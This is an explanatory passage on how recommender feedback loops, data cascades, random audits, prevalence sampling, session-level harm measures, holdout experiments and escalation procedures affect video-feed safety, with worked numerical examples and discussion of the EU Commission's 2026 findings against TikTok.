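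Theory can show more precisely when retraining settles down. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. In a video version of its coin-tossing example, suppose 70% of a group would finish dance videos without promotion, and promotion raises that rate by a quarter of the amount by which the model's prediction exceeds 50%. If the model predicts 70%, then 70 + (0.25 × 20) = 75% finish. Engineers retrain it to predict 75%, and 76.25% finish. After a few more rounds, the prediction and the result meet at about 76.7%.

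Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model back. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the data change little enough when the model changes and the measure of error has a suitable shape. If either condition fails, retraining may keep producing different models.

A stable model can have a larger error than an unstable one. In the dance example, a model that predicts 90% would push the finishing rate to 80%. Its prediction is ten points too high, but its average squared error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable model, because people who finish 80% of the time are easier to predict. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning what people prefer from steering them towards behaviour that suits the platform, both of which can reduce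 prediction error.

Feedback loops limit what live monitoring can detect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data collected there do not contradict the model even if a better one exists. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate predictions are always achievable, however strongly they influence the data, but that accurate ones are often undesirable. A team that watches only prediction error could miss a feed pushing users in a harmful direction.

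Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about strong feedback. Hardt divides watch time into a stable part, which does not depend on the model, and a part caused by the model's own prediction. Each round of retraining then gives:

next prediction = (stable part + feedback × current prediction) ÷ (1 + penalty)

The penalty is a setting that discourages large predictions during training. Suppose the stable part is 2 minutes for a cooking lesson and 1 minute for a rumour, but the first model predicts 1 minute for the lesson and 4 for the rumour. Each cell gives the predicted minutes for the lesson, then the rumour.

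| Version of the model | Feedback 0.5, no penalty | Feedback 1.5, no penalty | Feedback 1.5, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0, 4.0 | 1.0, 4.0 | 1.0, 4.0 |
| Second | 2.5, 3.0 | 3.5, 7.0 | 1.8, 3.5 |
| Third | 3.3, 2.5 | 7.3, 11.5 | 2.3, 3.1 |
| Fifth | 3.8, 2.1 | 21.3, 28.4 | 3.1, 2.6 |
| In the long run | 4.0, 2.0 | No limit | 4.0, 2.0 |

The lesson overtakes the rumour by the third version when feedback is weak. When feedback is strong and there is no penalty, the rumour keeps its undeserved lead permanently. Adding the penalty lets the lesson overtake the rumour, but later than it does under weak feedback.

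Hardt also shows how to estimate the strength of the feedback from three successive versions. In the column with feedback of 0.5, the prediction for the lesson rises by 1.5 minutes and then by 0.75. The ratio of the second change to the first is 0.5, which equals the strength of the feedback. With a penalty, engineers would multiply this ratio by one plus the penalty. The method fails if tastes or the strength of the feedback changes between versions.

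These results are proofs about an idealised system with unlimited data, and they require every kind of item to keep some exposure. A worse video can still settle at a higher value if its audience depends more on promotion. Without a penalty, a video with a stable part of 2 minutes and feedback of 0.2 settles at 2.5 minutes, while one with a stable part of 1.5 minutes and feedback of 0.7 settles at 5 minutes. The stable part also may not reflect quality, since some people will watch a cruel prank wherever the service ranks it.

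### Small errors that build into large failures

A compound failure is a large failure built from small errors that feed one another. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) studied data cascades, a kind of compound failure in which early problems with data cause growing trouble later. They interviewed 53 people building AI for uses such as health care, farming and wildlife conservation in India, the United States and several African countries. 92% described at least one cascade, and 45.3% described two or more in a single project.

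One team predicted where poachers would strike. Patrollers disputed the predictions, and the team then learned that its data omitted most of the attacks. Following the model could have concentrated patrols in some places and moved poaching to others. In road safety projects, a camera that shifted slightly in bad weather could stop a model from detecting traffic violations. Downstream problems caused by changes in the physical world sometimes took two or three years to appear. Teams had no good measures of data quality, so they relied on the accuracy of the whole system and often discovered problems only after deployment.

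The interviews are good evidence that cascades occur and that the people who build AI recognise them. The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts, and participants described their own projects, so the 92% is not an industry-wide rate. None of the listed projects was a recommender system, and Sambasivan and colleagues contrast the projects' fields, where data are scarce, with services that have plenty of click data.

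In *Cascade!*, a three-page position paper, Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to human oversight of recommender systems. They argue that people who check a recommender's data can introduce errors of their own, and that the system then learns from these errors, so its recommendations gradually get worse while still looking reasonable.

Suppose the invented service's classifier sends reviewers 80% of the videos promoting a certain scam, and they mistake a fifth of those for harmless adverts. Each retraining on these labels then cuts the share sent to reviewers by a fifth. After five retrainings, the classifier sends only 26% of the scam videos, and the share of all scam videos that reviewers stop has fallen from 64% to 21%. Reviewers are still 80% accurate on the scam videos they see, so a report on their work would not reveal the decline.

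Kennedy and colleagues offer no data showing that this has happened in a recommender system. They describe data cascades as among the best-known failures of such systems, but the study they cite is Sambasivan and colleagues'. Their argument that reviewers' mistakes could make a system's recommendations worse, and at worst cause the model to collapse, is conjecture. The mechanism is plausible, but the speed of decline in the scam example comes entirely from the example's assumptions.

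They also state that human oversight was correct only about half the time, citing a European Commission experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals. The summary by the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) instead reports that overseers were just as likely to follow an AI system's advice whether or not its designers had programmed it to be fair. This is strong evidence that a human check may fail to stop discrimination, but it doesn't measure how often overseers were correct, and the participants were not overseeing a feed.

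There is better evidence that oversight can be uneven. Kennedy and colleagues cite a review of Meta's effects in Israel and Palestine, which found that Meta detected potentially violating posts at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew. The likely reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Such a gap could sustain itself, because posts in the language with a classifier would also receive more labels, but the quoted parts of the review do not show that this happened.

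### Random exposure

A service can partly break the click loop by filling some places in the feed at random. This gives every eligible video a known chance of exposure, which is needed for weighting. If the invented service reserves 0.1% of its recommendations, it has 1 million random showings a day. Spreading them over 2 million uploads gives each video half a showing on average, so the service learns almost nothing about any one video. If it gives them to 10,000 randomly chosen videos instead, each gets 100 showings, and a video with a true click rate of 10% will usually get between 4 and 16 clicks.

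Random exposure has little commercial effect. If random videos get 2 clicks per 100 showings instead of 10, the service loses 80,000 of roughly 100 million daily clicks, or 0.08%. The harm to users may matter more. If 0.5% of videos break the rules, random exposure would show people about 5,000 violating videos a day. Staff can limit it to videos that have passed the usual filters and keep it out of children's feeds, but the resulting data then won't cover the excluded videos or audiences.

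Showing users randomly chosen videos improves the data about videos, but it does not necessarily keep users' interests from narrowing. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, adding a little randomness to a system with exact information about the user's interests made those interests drift faster, because it helped the system find the items whose appeal was growing fastest. Larger amounts of randomness slowed the drift. A steady supply of new items also helped, provided that the system recommended them.

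Chaney and colleagues advise companies to log at least what users did and which recommender was running at the time. Without that record, nobody can later work out how likely a user was to be shown a given item.

### Random audit samples

The remedy for selective labels is to audit a random sample of all uploads, including those that scored too low for review. If the invented service devotes 1% of its reviews to this audit, reviewers judge 1,440 random videos a day. If 0.5% of uploads break the rules, the daily sample will contain about 7 violations.

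One day's result is too noisy to use, since chance could produce anything from 2 to 13 violations. Over 30 days the audit covers 43,200 videos and should contain about 216 violations. Staff can then estimate the share of uploads that break the rules to within about 0.07 percentage points. They can also estimate the share of violations the classifier picks out, which they couldn't do with any amount of data from the ordinary queue. If it had picked out 173 of the 216, or 80%, the true share would probably be between 75% and 85%.

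On a busy day, the audit takes reviewers' time away from the queue. About 5% of queued videos break the rules, so the same 1,440 reviews would cover 72 violations in the queue, compared with 7 in the audit. On an ordinary day, reviewers can do about 14,000 more reviews than the queue needs, so the audit delays nothing.

Reviewers' mistakes can distort the estimate. If they catch 90% of violations and wrongly flag 5% of harmless videos, a day's audit produces about 6 correct flags and 72 wrong ones. Counting every flag as a violation would put the share of uploads that break the rules at 5.4%, more than ten times the true figure. A second reviewer should therefore check the 78 flagged videos separately, as in the audit of a language model. The service should also mix audit videos into the ordinary queue, where violations are more common, and hide the scores from reviewers.

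Lykouris and Weng criticise setting aside a fixed share of reviewers for labelling, because it wastes reviewers' time when uploads surge. Their alternative, described earlier, directs reviews to types of content on which the software has little data. This works well for known types, but software that sorts videos by familiar features may mistake a new scam for an ordinary advert. A fixed share helps cover such unfamiliar content, and 1% is small enough to be worth setting aside.

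Audit labels can also help train the classifier, with weights like those used for exposure. A video outside the queue had a 1,440-in-2-million chance of review, so its label stands for about 1,390 videos, while the label on a queued video stands for one. One careless audit decision can distort training as much as 1,390 careless decisions in the queue. This is another reason to have a second person check the flags and to recheck some of the clearances.

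### Separate tests and dated labels

Engineers should not test a model on the audit labels they used to train it, since a model can do well on familiar examples and badly on new ones. The service could keep half the audit for testing. After 30 days, the test half would contain about 108 violations, and the margin on the 80% estimate would widen from about 5 points to 7.5. All copies of a video should go into the same half, because otherwise a scam that someone uploaded 50 times could appear in both.

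Old recommendation data are a poor test of new recommenders. Chaney and colleagues warn that such data favour recommenders similar to the one running when users made their choices. They give the example of MovieLens, whose public data researchers often use for testing. Its users were already getting recommendations from one particular family of methods, so those methods will probably score well on the data.

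Labels also go out of date when the rules change. Suppose the invented service bans undisclosed paid health endorsements in June. A reviewer who cleared one in March was right at the time, but a classifier trained on that label would now learn the wrong rule. Each label should therefore record the date, the version of the policy that applied, whether the video came from the queue, an appeal or the random audit, and whether the reviewer saw a score. Poor documentation caused cascades for about a fifth of the people Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed. Some teams had to throw away data, and they mostly discovered the problem by chance.

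Rechecking every old label takes a lot of staff time. In 300 days, the service's reviewers produce 39 million labels from the queue. If 2% of these concern health endorsements, rechecking those 780,000 would occupy the whole staff for more than five days. Staff could first recheck a random sample of 2,000, which would take six reviewers one day. If only a few labels change, the old set is still usable. If 40% change, engineers should drop the old labels on health endorsements and train on new ones.

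Any recheck should start with the test items. Until reviewers have judged them under the new policy, a classifier that follows that policy will appear to make mistakes, and engineers may reject it in favour of one that still follows the old policy.

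## Measuring harm that no single item shows

Harm can build up from a run of videos that are each acceptable, and accurate labels on single videos do not reveal it. Staff have to measure what each person saw over time to find it.

### Why item review misses it

Some of the most detailed figures come from a lawsuit. In a letter to TikTok in August, two US senators (2026) cited Bloomberg's reporting on the company's internal review of the account of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. In his last two weeks he viewed 7,563 videos. About 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles, but only about 10% broke TikTok's rules.

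If reviewers had stopped every violating video before it reached him, and all of those videos were sad, they would have removed about 756 videos and left 6,807. Of those, 4,765 would still have been sad, so the share of sad videos would have fallen from 73% to 70%. These figures describe one account and cannot establish what caused his death, but they show how little item review could have changed the mix of videos he saw.

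The risk from sad videos depends on how many a person gets and how close together, which a rule about single videos cannot take into account, however strict it is. Most viewers can watch one such video without harm, and a ban would silence people who want to talk about a bereavement or an illness.

### A measure of sequences

A simple measure is the share of a user's last 100 recommendations that deal with one sensitive theme, such as weight loss. The service then counts the users whose share is above a limit, say 30%.

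This count can reveal what an average hides. Suppose 2% of all recommendations on the invented video service are about weight loss. If every user gets two in 100, nobody is near the limit. If one user in 40 gets 80 in 100 and the rest get none, the average is still 2%. A user study cited in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) found that the median TikTok user watches about 90 videos a day. At that rate, the service's billion daily recommendations would go to about 11 million people, and one in 40 of them, about 280,000, would get mostly weight-loss videos.

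For the median user, 100 recommendations cover about a day. The teenager in the TikTok review watched about 540 videos a day, so 100 would have covered less than five hours for him. A service therefore needs a second window set by time, such as a week, to distinguish one bad evening from a lasting pattern. It could also record the longest unbroken run of recommendations on a theme, the share watched after midnight, and how much less often the theme appears after the user taps "not interested".

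Software has to assign the themes, and its consistent mistakes distort the counts more than its random ones. If it wrongly labels a random 5% of other videos as weight loss, it adds about five to a user's count and rarely pushes anyone over the limit of 30. If it labels home cooking videos as weight loss, everyone who watches a lot of them crosses the limit. Staff should check the video labels for users above the limit before relying on the count.

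### Reviewing whole sessions

A count of the videos about eating disorders in a session is the same whether 40 are by people recovering from one or 40 promote one. A person who looks through the session in order can usually tell the difference, and may also notice that the videos became more extreme or that the user kept skipping them.

Viewing histories are sensitive even without a name attached, because they can reveal an illness, a religion or a home town. A service could limit the intrusion in several ways:

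- Software replaces the account with a random code and removes searches, messages and location.
- It gives an age band and marks late-night viewing, but leaves out exact ages and times.
- Reviewers see a short description of each video and open the video itself only when they need to. Videos from very small accounts stay closed, since they could identify the viewer.
- The service logs each time someone opens a session, deletes the session after a fixed period, and publishes figures only for large groups.

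Users who consent could let reviewers see more, though people who consent may differ from those who refuse.

If a session of 100 videos takes ten minutes to review, one reviewer can judge 36 sessions a day. Ten reviewers, or 2.5% of the invented service's staff, can judge 360. If 0.5% of users are over the limit, a random sample of 360 sessions will include only about two from these users. The service could therefore draw half the sessions from users over the limit and half from everyone else, since reviewers might notice a harmful theme in the second half that is not yet on the list.

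### Estimating prevalence

For content that does break the rules, the standard measure is prevalence, the share of all views that go to it. Software draws views at random from the day's log, so a video with a million views is far more likely to come up than a video with ten. People label the video behind each view, and the share they label as violating is the estimated prevalence. The random audit described earlier drew from uploads instead, so it gave videos that nobody watched the same weight as popular ones.

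The number of labels depends on how rare violations are and how precise the estimate must be. At 95% confidence:

labels needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

Here p is the true rate. For a rate of 0.1% and a margin of 0.02 percentage points, the required sample is 1.96² × 0.001 × 0.999 ÷ 0.0002² ≈ 96,000 items. Judging them would take two-thirds of the daily capacity of the invented service's 400 reviewers, and the sample would contain only about 96 violations.

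Oversampling likely violations reduces the work. Suppose a classifier gives high scores to 2% of views, and that 2% includes 80% of the violating views.

| | High-scoring views | All other views |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all views | 2% | 98% |
| Rate of violations | 4% | 0.02% |
| Views labelled | 7,000 | 24,000 |
| Violations expected | 280 | 5 |

High-scoring views are heavily overrepresented in the sample, so staff can't just add the two groups together. They weight each group's rate by its share of all views: (0.02 × 280 ÷ 7,000) + (0.98 × 5 ÷ 24,000) ≈ 0.1%. The margin is still 0.02 percentage points, but the estimate needs 31,000 labels instead of 96,000.

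In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest, their employer, estimates this prevalence every day. Pinterest samples items with probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score, and adds a small minimum to the score so that every item can be selected. It then divides each result by the item's chance of selection. Over a year, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations in three policy areas as sampling by views alone, with the same number of labels.

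Relying too heavily on the score to choose which items to label makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the score narrowed the interval by about 46%, which would otherwise have taken more than three times as many labels. Using the score's fourth power instead made the interval 2.9 times as wide. As with clicks weighted by exposure, tiny chances of selection make the estimate erratic. The interval also widens if the classifier gets worse, but the estimate hardly shifts because the weights correct for the score's effect on which items are selected.

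Wrong labels are a bigger threat. If labellers catch a share r of violations and wrongly flag a share f of harmless views, then:

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

With a true rate of 0.1%, r at 90% and f at only 0.1%, the measured rate is 0.19%, almost double the true rate. Staff can reverse the formula to correct the estimate, but they need to know f very precisely. If they believe f is 0.15%, the corrected rate is 0.04%, less than half the true rate. Few reviewers working alone are accurate enough to keep f at 0.1%, so second reviews of flagged views matter more here than in the ordinary queue.

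Pinterest has a language model do most of the labelling, which makes daily estimates affordable. Before using a measure, its staff test the model's labels against the majority vote of three people. They also keep having people check a random part of each sample to catch errors in the model's labels.

Some violations are so rare that a whole day's sample may contain none, and an estimate of zero would be misleading. For violations with rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, Facebook instead reported an upper limit on the rate that allowed for errors in both sampling and labelling (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020, *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*).

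Prevalence doesn't measure how violating views are distributed among users. At a prevalence of 0.1%, if violating views fall at random on people who each watch 90 videos a day, about 8.6% of users see at least one that day. If the same views are concentrated among people who see nine each, only 1% of users see any, but each of them is harmed much more. Measuring this distribution requires sampling users, then sampling what each one saw. Dobi and colleagues propose the same two-stage design but leave it for future work.

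The two-stage approach also suits the sequence measure, but it requires many labels. If 0.5% of users are over the limit, estimating that share to within 0.1 percentage points takes a sample of about 19,000 users. At 100 recommendations each, that means 1.9 million theme labels. People could not supply that many, but Pinterest's system already labels more than a million items a day. At that rate, software could do the work in two days while people checked some of the labels.

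### What other instruments can show

Researchers cannot tell from view counts why the system chose certain items or how those items affected the viewer, so they use five other instruments to study those questions.

| Instrument | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | How the feed responds to behaviour that researchers control | How many real users behave that way, and how the feed affects them |
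| Donated data | What real users saw, in order | What people who did not donate saw |
| Surveys | How people felt or what they believed | Which recommendations, if any, were responsible |
| Experiments on real feeds | Whether a change altered what people saw, did or thought | Effects that appear only after years, or when everyone's feed changes |
| Holdout groups | The long-run effect of a change | Effects that also reach the holdout group |

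A test account is a fake user that follows a script. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) sets out the usual steps: researchers choose a question, write a profile and a sequence of actions, have software or people carry them out, and record what the platform recommends. Because the researchers control every action, they can change one thing, such as the declared age, and compare the feeds. A 2025 audit of TikTok, YouTube and Instagram found that accounts registered as 13-year-olds encountered harmful content faster and more often than accounts of older users.

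Audit results depend heavily on the theme. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used language models to run 68 accounts that showed interest in subjects such as climate change and vaccines. TikTok soon moved them towards popular, safe topics. On US politics, accounts drifted towards videos that opposed their assigned views, perhaps because of events at the time. By contrast, Dittmer (2026) reports in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that Amnesty International found a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream that included suicidal thoughts in less than an hour. A service may steer users away from one subject and deeper into another, so both findings can be true, and an audit of one theme is poor evidence about the rest.

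Test accounts also have to resemble real use. Earlier TikTok audits mostly tested the website, so *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) developed a method for the mobile app. Donated data avoid the problem because users download their own histories and give them to researchers. Without the estimate of 90 videos a day, which came from real histories, an auditor would not know whether a script of 500 videos imitates an evening or a week. But donors choose to take part, and people in distress may be less willing to share what they watched.

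Surveys can measure things that logs don't record, such as whether someone felt worse afterwards, but people stop answering them. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) collected 16,823 survey responses when people signed up, 5,700 in the week before the US election of November 2024, and 3,739 in the week before the inauguration. If the people who dropped out had reacted differently from those who stayed, the results of the last survey would be biased.

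That project was mainly an experiment on real feeds. It recruited 9,386 adults and tested five alternative ways of ranking the posts in their social media feeds against a control group. Four were designed to reduce political polarisation and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news. The researchers recorded what people saw and did, as well as their survey answers. The paper's subtitle describes the outcome as "Reducing Polarization on Social Media without Sacrificing Engagement".

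*Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, describes two earlier experiments, published in 2023, that did not make people's attitudes less polarised. One showed people on Facebook and Instagram less from sources that shared their politics, and the other showed people fewer reshared posts.

A null result of this kind rules out a large, quick effect on the people tested, but not a small one. A study with two groups of 1,500 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations. If only 600 people in each group answer the final survey, the difference has to be about 0.16 for the same chance of detection. The result also does not show what would happen if the service changed for everyone, because a feed alters how people interact with one another. Effects on attitudes to political opponents are also a poor guide to how diet videos affect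 a vulnerable teenager.

### Holdout groups and their cost

A holdout group consists of users who stay on an older or different version of the system, often for months, while everyone else gets the new one. Because membership is random, a lasting difference between the two groups is good evidence of the new version's effects. The comparison is weaker when the new version also affects the holdout group. For example, if creators start making videos to suit the new ranking, users in the holdout group will see those videos too.

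A TikTok experiment shows the ethical danger of withholding a safeguard to measure its effect. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026) reports that the company switched off a safeguard against runs of harmful content for 10% of its US users, about 15 million people. A 16-year-old whose account TikTok later reviewed was randomly assigned to that group in January 2022. An internal document described the decision as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily users and other core metrics. TikTok told Bloomberg that it was deeply committed to users' safety and well-being. The senators have asked for the experiment's results, including how well the safeguard worked.

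Measuring the safeguard's effect on harm would not have needed 15 million people. Suppose 0.5% of users are over the limit for sad videos without a safeguard and 0.4% with it. By the formula used earlier for reviewers' test items, the number needed in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.005 × 0.995 + 0.004 × 0.996) ÷ 0.001² ≈ 70,000

A group of 15 million makes sense only for detecting tiny changes. If half of all users open the app on a given day, a group that large could reveal a difference of about 0.04 percentage points in that share. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, discusses TikTok's later safeguards but gives no such figures for their effect, so the public cannot weigh what the company learned from the experiment against any harm it did to users. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) similarly criticizes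 regulators, whose first joint report on platform risks named no good practices.

Users in a holdout group avoid a possible risk when the feature withheld from them is meant to raise watch time, but they lose a protection when it is a safeguard. When testing a safeguard, a service could keep minors out of the holdout group, keep the group small and short-lived, and set in advance the level of harm at which everyone gets the safeguard. It could also introduce the safeguard to users in random order over a few weeks, which allows a brief comparison and leaves nobody without it for long. According to PPC Land's *systemic risk*, the EU's Digital Services Act includes testing recommender systems among the measures platforms can take to reduce risk, so the law and the ethics of experiments will sometimes conflict.

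### The European Commission's findings on TikTok

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires the largest platforms to look for harm of this kind themselves. The duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). Under Article 34, these services must assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before they introduce functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must consider the design of their recommender systems and keep the supporting documents for three years. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, while considering users' fundamental rights.

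Isola recounts that the European Commission, which enforces these duties, issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. The February and November findings concerned the design of the app and its feed, and the July findings concerned the protection of minors.

The findings of 6 February concerned addictive design, including endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the personalised feed. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok disregarded important signs of compulsive use in its risk assessment, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also thought that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss and that its parental controls required too much time and skill from parents. It suggested phasing out endless scrolling, adding effective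 breaks and adapting the recommender system.

The findings of 6 November dealt with rabbit holes, a concern that the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes as repeated exposure to content about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reported from a briefing by officials that investigators deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. They analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts, and also obtained internal documents and data.

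The Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok did not properly assess how its algorithm leads users into rabbit holes, and that its safeguards do not work well enough. TikTok's "dispersion" models, meant to break up runs of similar videos, left too much repetition. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something.

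Isola's analysis of TikTok's own 2025 risk report supports part of this criticism. In the report, TikTok recognises the danger of what it calls "Concentrated Content" and rates the wider category of risk as medium once safeguards are in place, but it does not say how much repetition the dispersion models allow. It bases the rating partly on the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that TikTok does not remove, so the number of removals does not show whether dispersion works. Isola adds that TikTok measures user tools by how many people adopt them. A count of users over a limit, before and after each safeguard, would be much better evidence.

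The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time to choose videos, make its controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time would change the order of the feed. In the scoring example from the first section, with the original weights on likes and shares, removing minutes watched puts the friend's holiday clip first with 2.4 points and the rumour second with 1.9. But the change would not by itself prevent repetition, because a user who likes sad videos would still get more of them. Testing would have to check whether runs of similar videos became shorter.

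In a statement quoted in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026), TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct and intuitive control. The company can now examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms a breach, it could fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

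Outsiders cannot yet judge who is right about the feed, because the Commission is keeping its specific test methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for them. The secrecy is sensible, but it leaves other platforms without a standard to meet. Dittmer, who works on the subject for Amnesty International, wants regulators to set binding design standards and make companies prove that they comply.

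### Keeping a measure useful

Platforms can prepare for any test they know about, including their own. Suppose managers tell the team that runs the feed to reduce the number of users who get more than 30 sad videos in 100. The easiest solution is to cap sad videos at 30. The count falls to zero, but almost a third of the videos shown to the worst-affected users are still sad. The team could also split the theme into "sadness" and "loneliness" and show 30 of each. A model trained to meet the limit may produce the same results without anyone intending it.

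If the service reports the full distribution of users, not just those over a limit, reviewers can see when many users are clustered just below it. The service can also hide some measures from the team that runs the feed, and compare the official count with surveys and reviews of randomly chosen sessions. If the count falls by half but reviewers find as many worrying sessions as before, the measure has probably stopped working.

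A measure also becomes less accurate over time even when nobody games it. For example, users invent new words for extreme dieting, and theme labels based on last year's words miss them. Updating the label definitions fixes this, but the new figures are then no longer comparable with earlier ones.

Suppose the invented service's ban on undisclosed paid health endorsements takes effect in June. Measured prevalence is 0.10% in March under the old rules and 0.15% in June under the new ones. Staff also label the June sample under the old rules and get 0.09%, so the apparent 50% rise comes from the change in definition. To compare the two months under the new rules, they could multiply the March figure by the ratio of the two June results, 0.15 ÷ 0.09. This gives 0.167% for March, which suggests that prevalence fell by 10% by June.

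Rescaling is accurate only if paid endorsements rose or fell in step with everything else. The service can check this by relabelling the stored March sample under the new rules. If endorsements made up 0.03% of views in March and 0.06% in June, prevalence under the new rules rose from 0.13% to 0.15%. With a margin of error of 0.02 points on each day's estimate, the service would need to compare several weeks of samples to be confident of a rise that small.

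Pinterest does much the same. Dobi and colleagues record the version of each policy and of the instructions to the model, and periodically relabel old samples. When engineers replace the model that supplies the risk scores, they run the old and new versions side by side and check that the estimates differ by no more than chance would explain.

Old samples of single videos are fairly easy to keep because they need not contain anything about the viewers, but sessions are harder. If a service deletes sessions after a month to protect privacy, or keeps only their theme labels, it cannot relabel them when it adds a theme. It could keep a small set of sessions from users who agree to long storage, and rerun the same test-account scripts every month. The consenting users will not represent everyone, but the service can apply each new definition to the same stored sessions and see how much of a change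 in the measurements comes from the definition.

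## Escalating a warning into a change to the feed

Escalation means passing a problem to someone with more authority or expertise, under conditions and deadlines that staff agreed beforehand. Suppose the share of the invented video service's users who are over the limit for sad videos rises from 0.5% on Monday to 0.8% by Thursday. The analyst who runs the count cannot change the ranking model, and the engineers who can are preparing next week's release and have not seen the figure.

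### What an escalation path specifies

The table shows one possible path for a single video and one for a pattern. The numbers are illustrative, and a real service would adjust them after testing.

| | One suspicious video | A pattern across the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Classifier score above 0.40 and over 5,000 views in an hour; software holds the video back | Share of users over a limit rises by 0.2 points within a week |
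| Owner | Senior reviewer on shift for that language | Incident lead on call |
| Evidence | The video, user reports and hourly views | The count by country, age band and model version, plus 20 sessions |
| Deadline | 30 minutes | 4 hours |
| If nobody answers | The video stays held back and software calls a deputy | Software calls a deputy after 15 minutes; after 4 hours it restores the previous model if the rise began with a release |
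| Who may act | Any reviewer may hold back or release the video | The incident lead may switch off a feature or restore an earlier ranking model |

Without a rule for unanswered warnings, the feed keeps running as before when nobody responds, which is the worst outcome if the warning is right. But a hold also needs a time limit. If the deputy doesn't answer either, most held videos should return to recommendations after, say, 12 hours, with exceptions for suspected threats and other severe harm. Otherwise an understaffed team would in effect ban videos by never reviewing them.

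The people on duty when a warning arrives should have the power to stop something. A single reviewer can safely hold back one video, because a colleague can undo a mistake within the hour. Restoring an earlier model affects every user, so only a few trained people should be able to do it, with one of them always on call. They should not need permission from the team whose release they are reversing, and the process fails if a manager responsible for growth can quietly overrule them. Restarting can be slower than stopping, and might require two people to agree that the fault is gone.

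### One item or a pattern

Escalating a single video usually settles a question about that video, such as whether a slogan is a threat in the local dialect. A pattern in the feed may include no videos that break a rule, and even if some do, removing them one by one may not end the pattern.

Suppose 40 reviewers each correctly exclude a different clip of a choking game on the same afternoon, and the software closes all 40 jobs. The ranking model still predicts that people who finished one clip will finish another, so it promotes the next upload. Somebody has to stop the system from recommending the subject or change the model, but no reviewer has seen enough clips to ask for that. The software that groups successful appeals can also group escalated videos and open a separate escalation for any group that grows unusually fast.

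The owner of a pattern then needs evidence about its cause. If the rise appears only among users on a new model, the release probably caused it, and restoring the old model should help. If the rise also appears in a holdout group on the old model, a news event or a change in what creators upload is more likely. Restoring the old model would then help little, and the incident lead might limit recommendations of the subject instead.

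### What an hour's delay costs

Suppose a harmful video has 1,000 views and the total doubles every hour. After six hours it has 1,000 × 2⁶ = 64,000.

| Hours until someone stops it | Views by then | Share of the six-hour total prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 97% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 88% |
| 5 | 32,000 | 50% |
| 6 | 64,000 | 0% |

When a video's total views double every hour, cutting the turnaround time from six hours to five halves the views it gets before a decision takes effect. No video keeps doubling for long, because it runs out of people to reach. If the video stops at 64,000 views, even a careful decision the next day comes too late to prevent any of them.

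### Holding back and slowing down

Holding a video back stops that growth while the video waits for review, but it also delays harmless videos. If 5% of flagged videos violate the rules, the service delays 19 harmless videos for each harmful one. At that rate, if the invented service held back the videos in all 130,000 jobs on an ordinary day, it would stop 6,500 violating videos from spreading and delay 123,500 others.

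If the harmful and harmless videos would have had similar audiences, holding back is worthwhile when:

harm per violating view × p > loss per delayed harmless view × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of flagged videos that violate. At 5%, a view of a violating video must do more than 19 times as much damage as the loss of a view of a harmless one. That is plausible for a video inciting an attack but doubtful for a mild insult. The loss also depends on timing, since a cooking lesson can wait until tomorrow but a video about tonight's vote may be useless by then. People can also exploit the rule by mass-reporting a rival's video to keep it out of the feed, so the trigger should give little weight to accounts whose reports are usually wrong.

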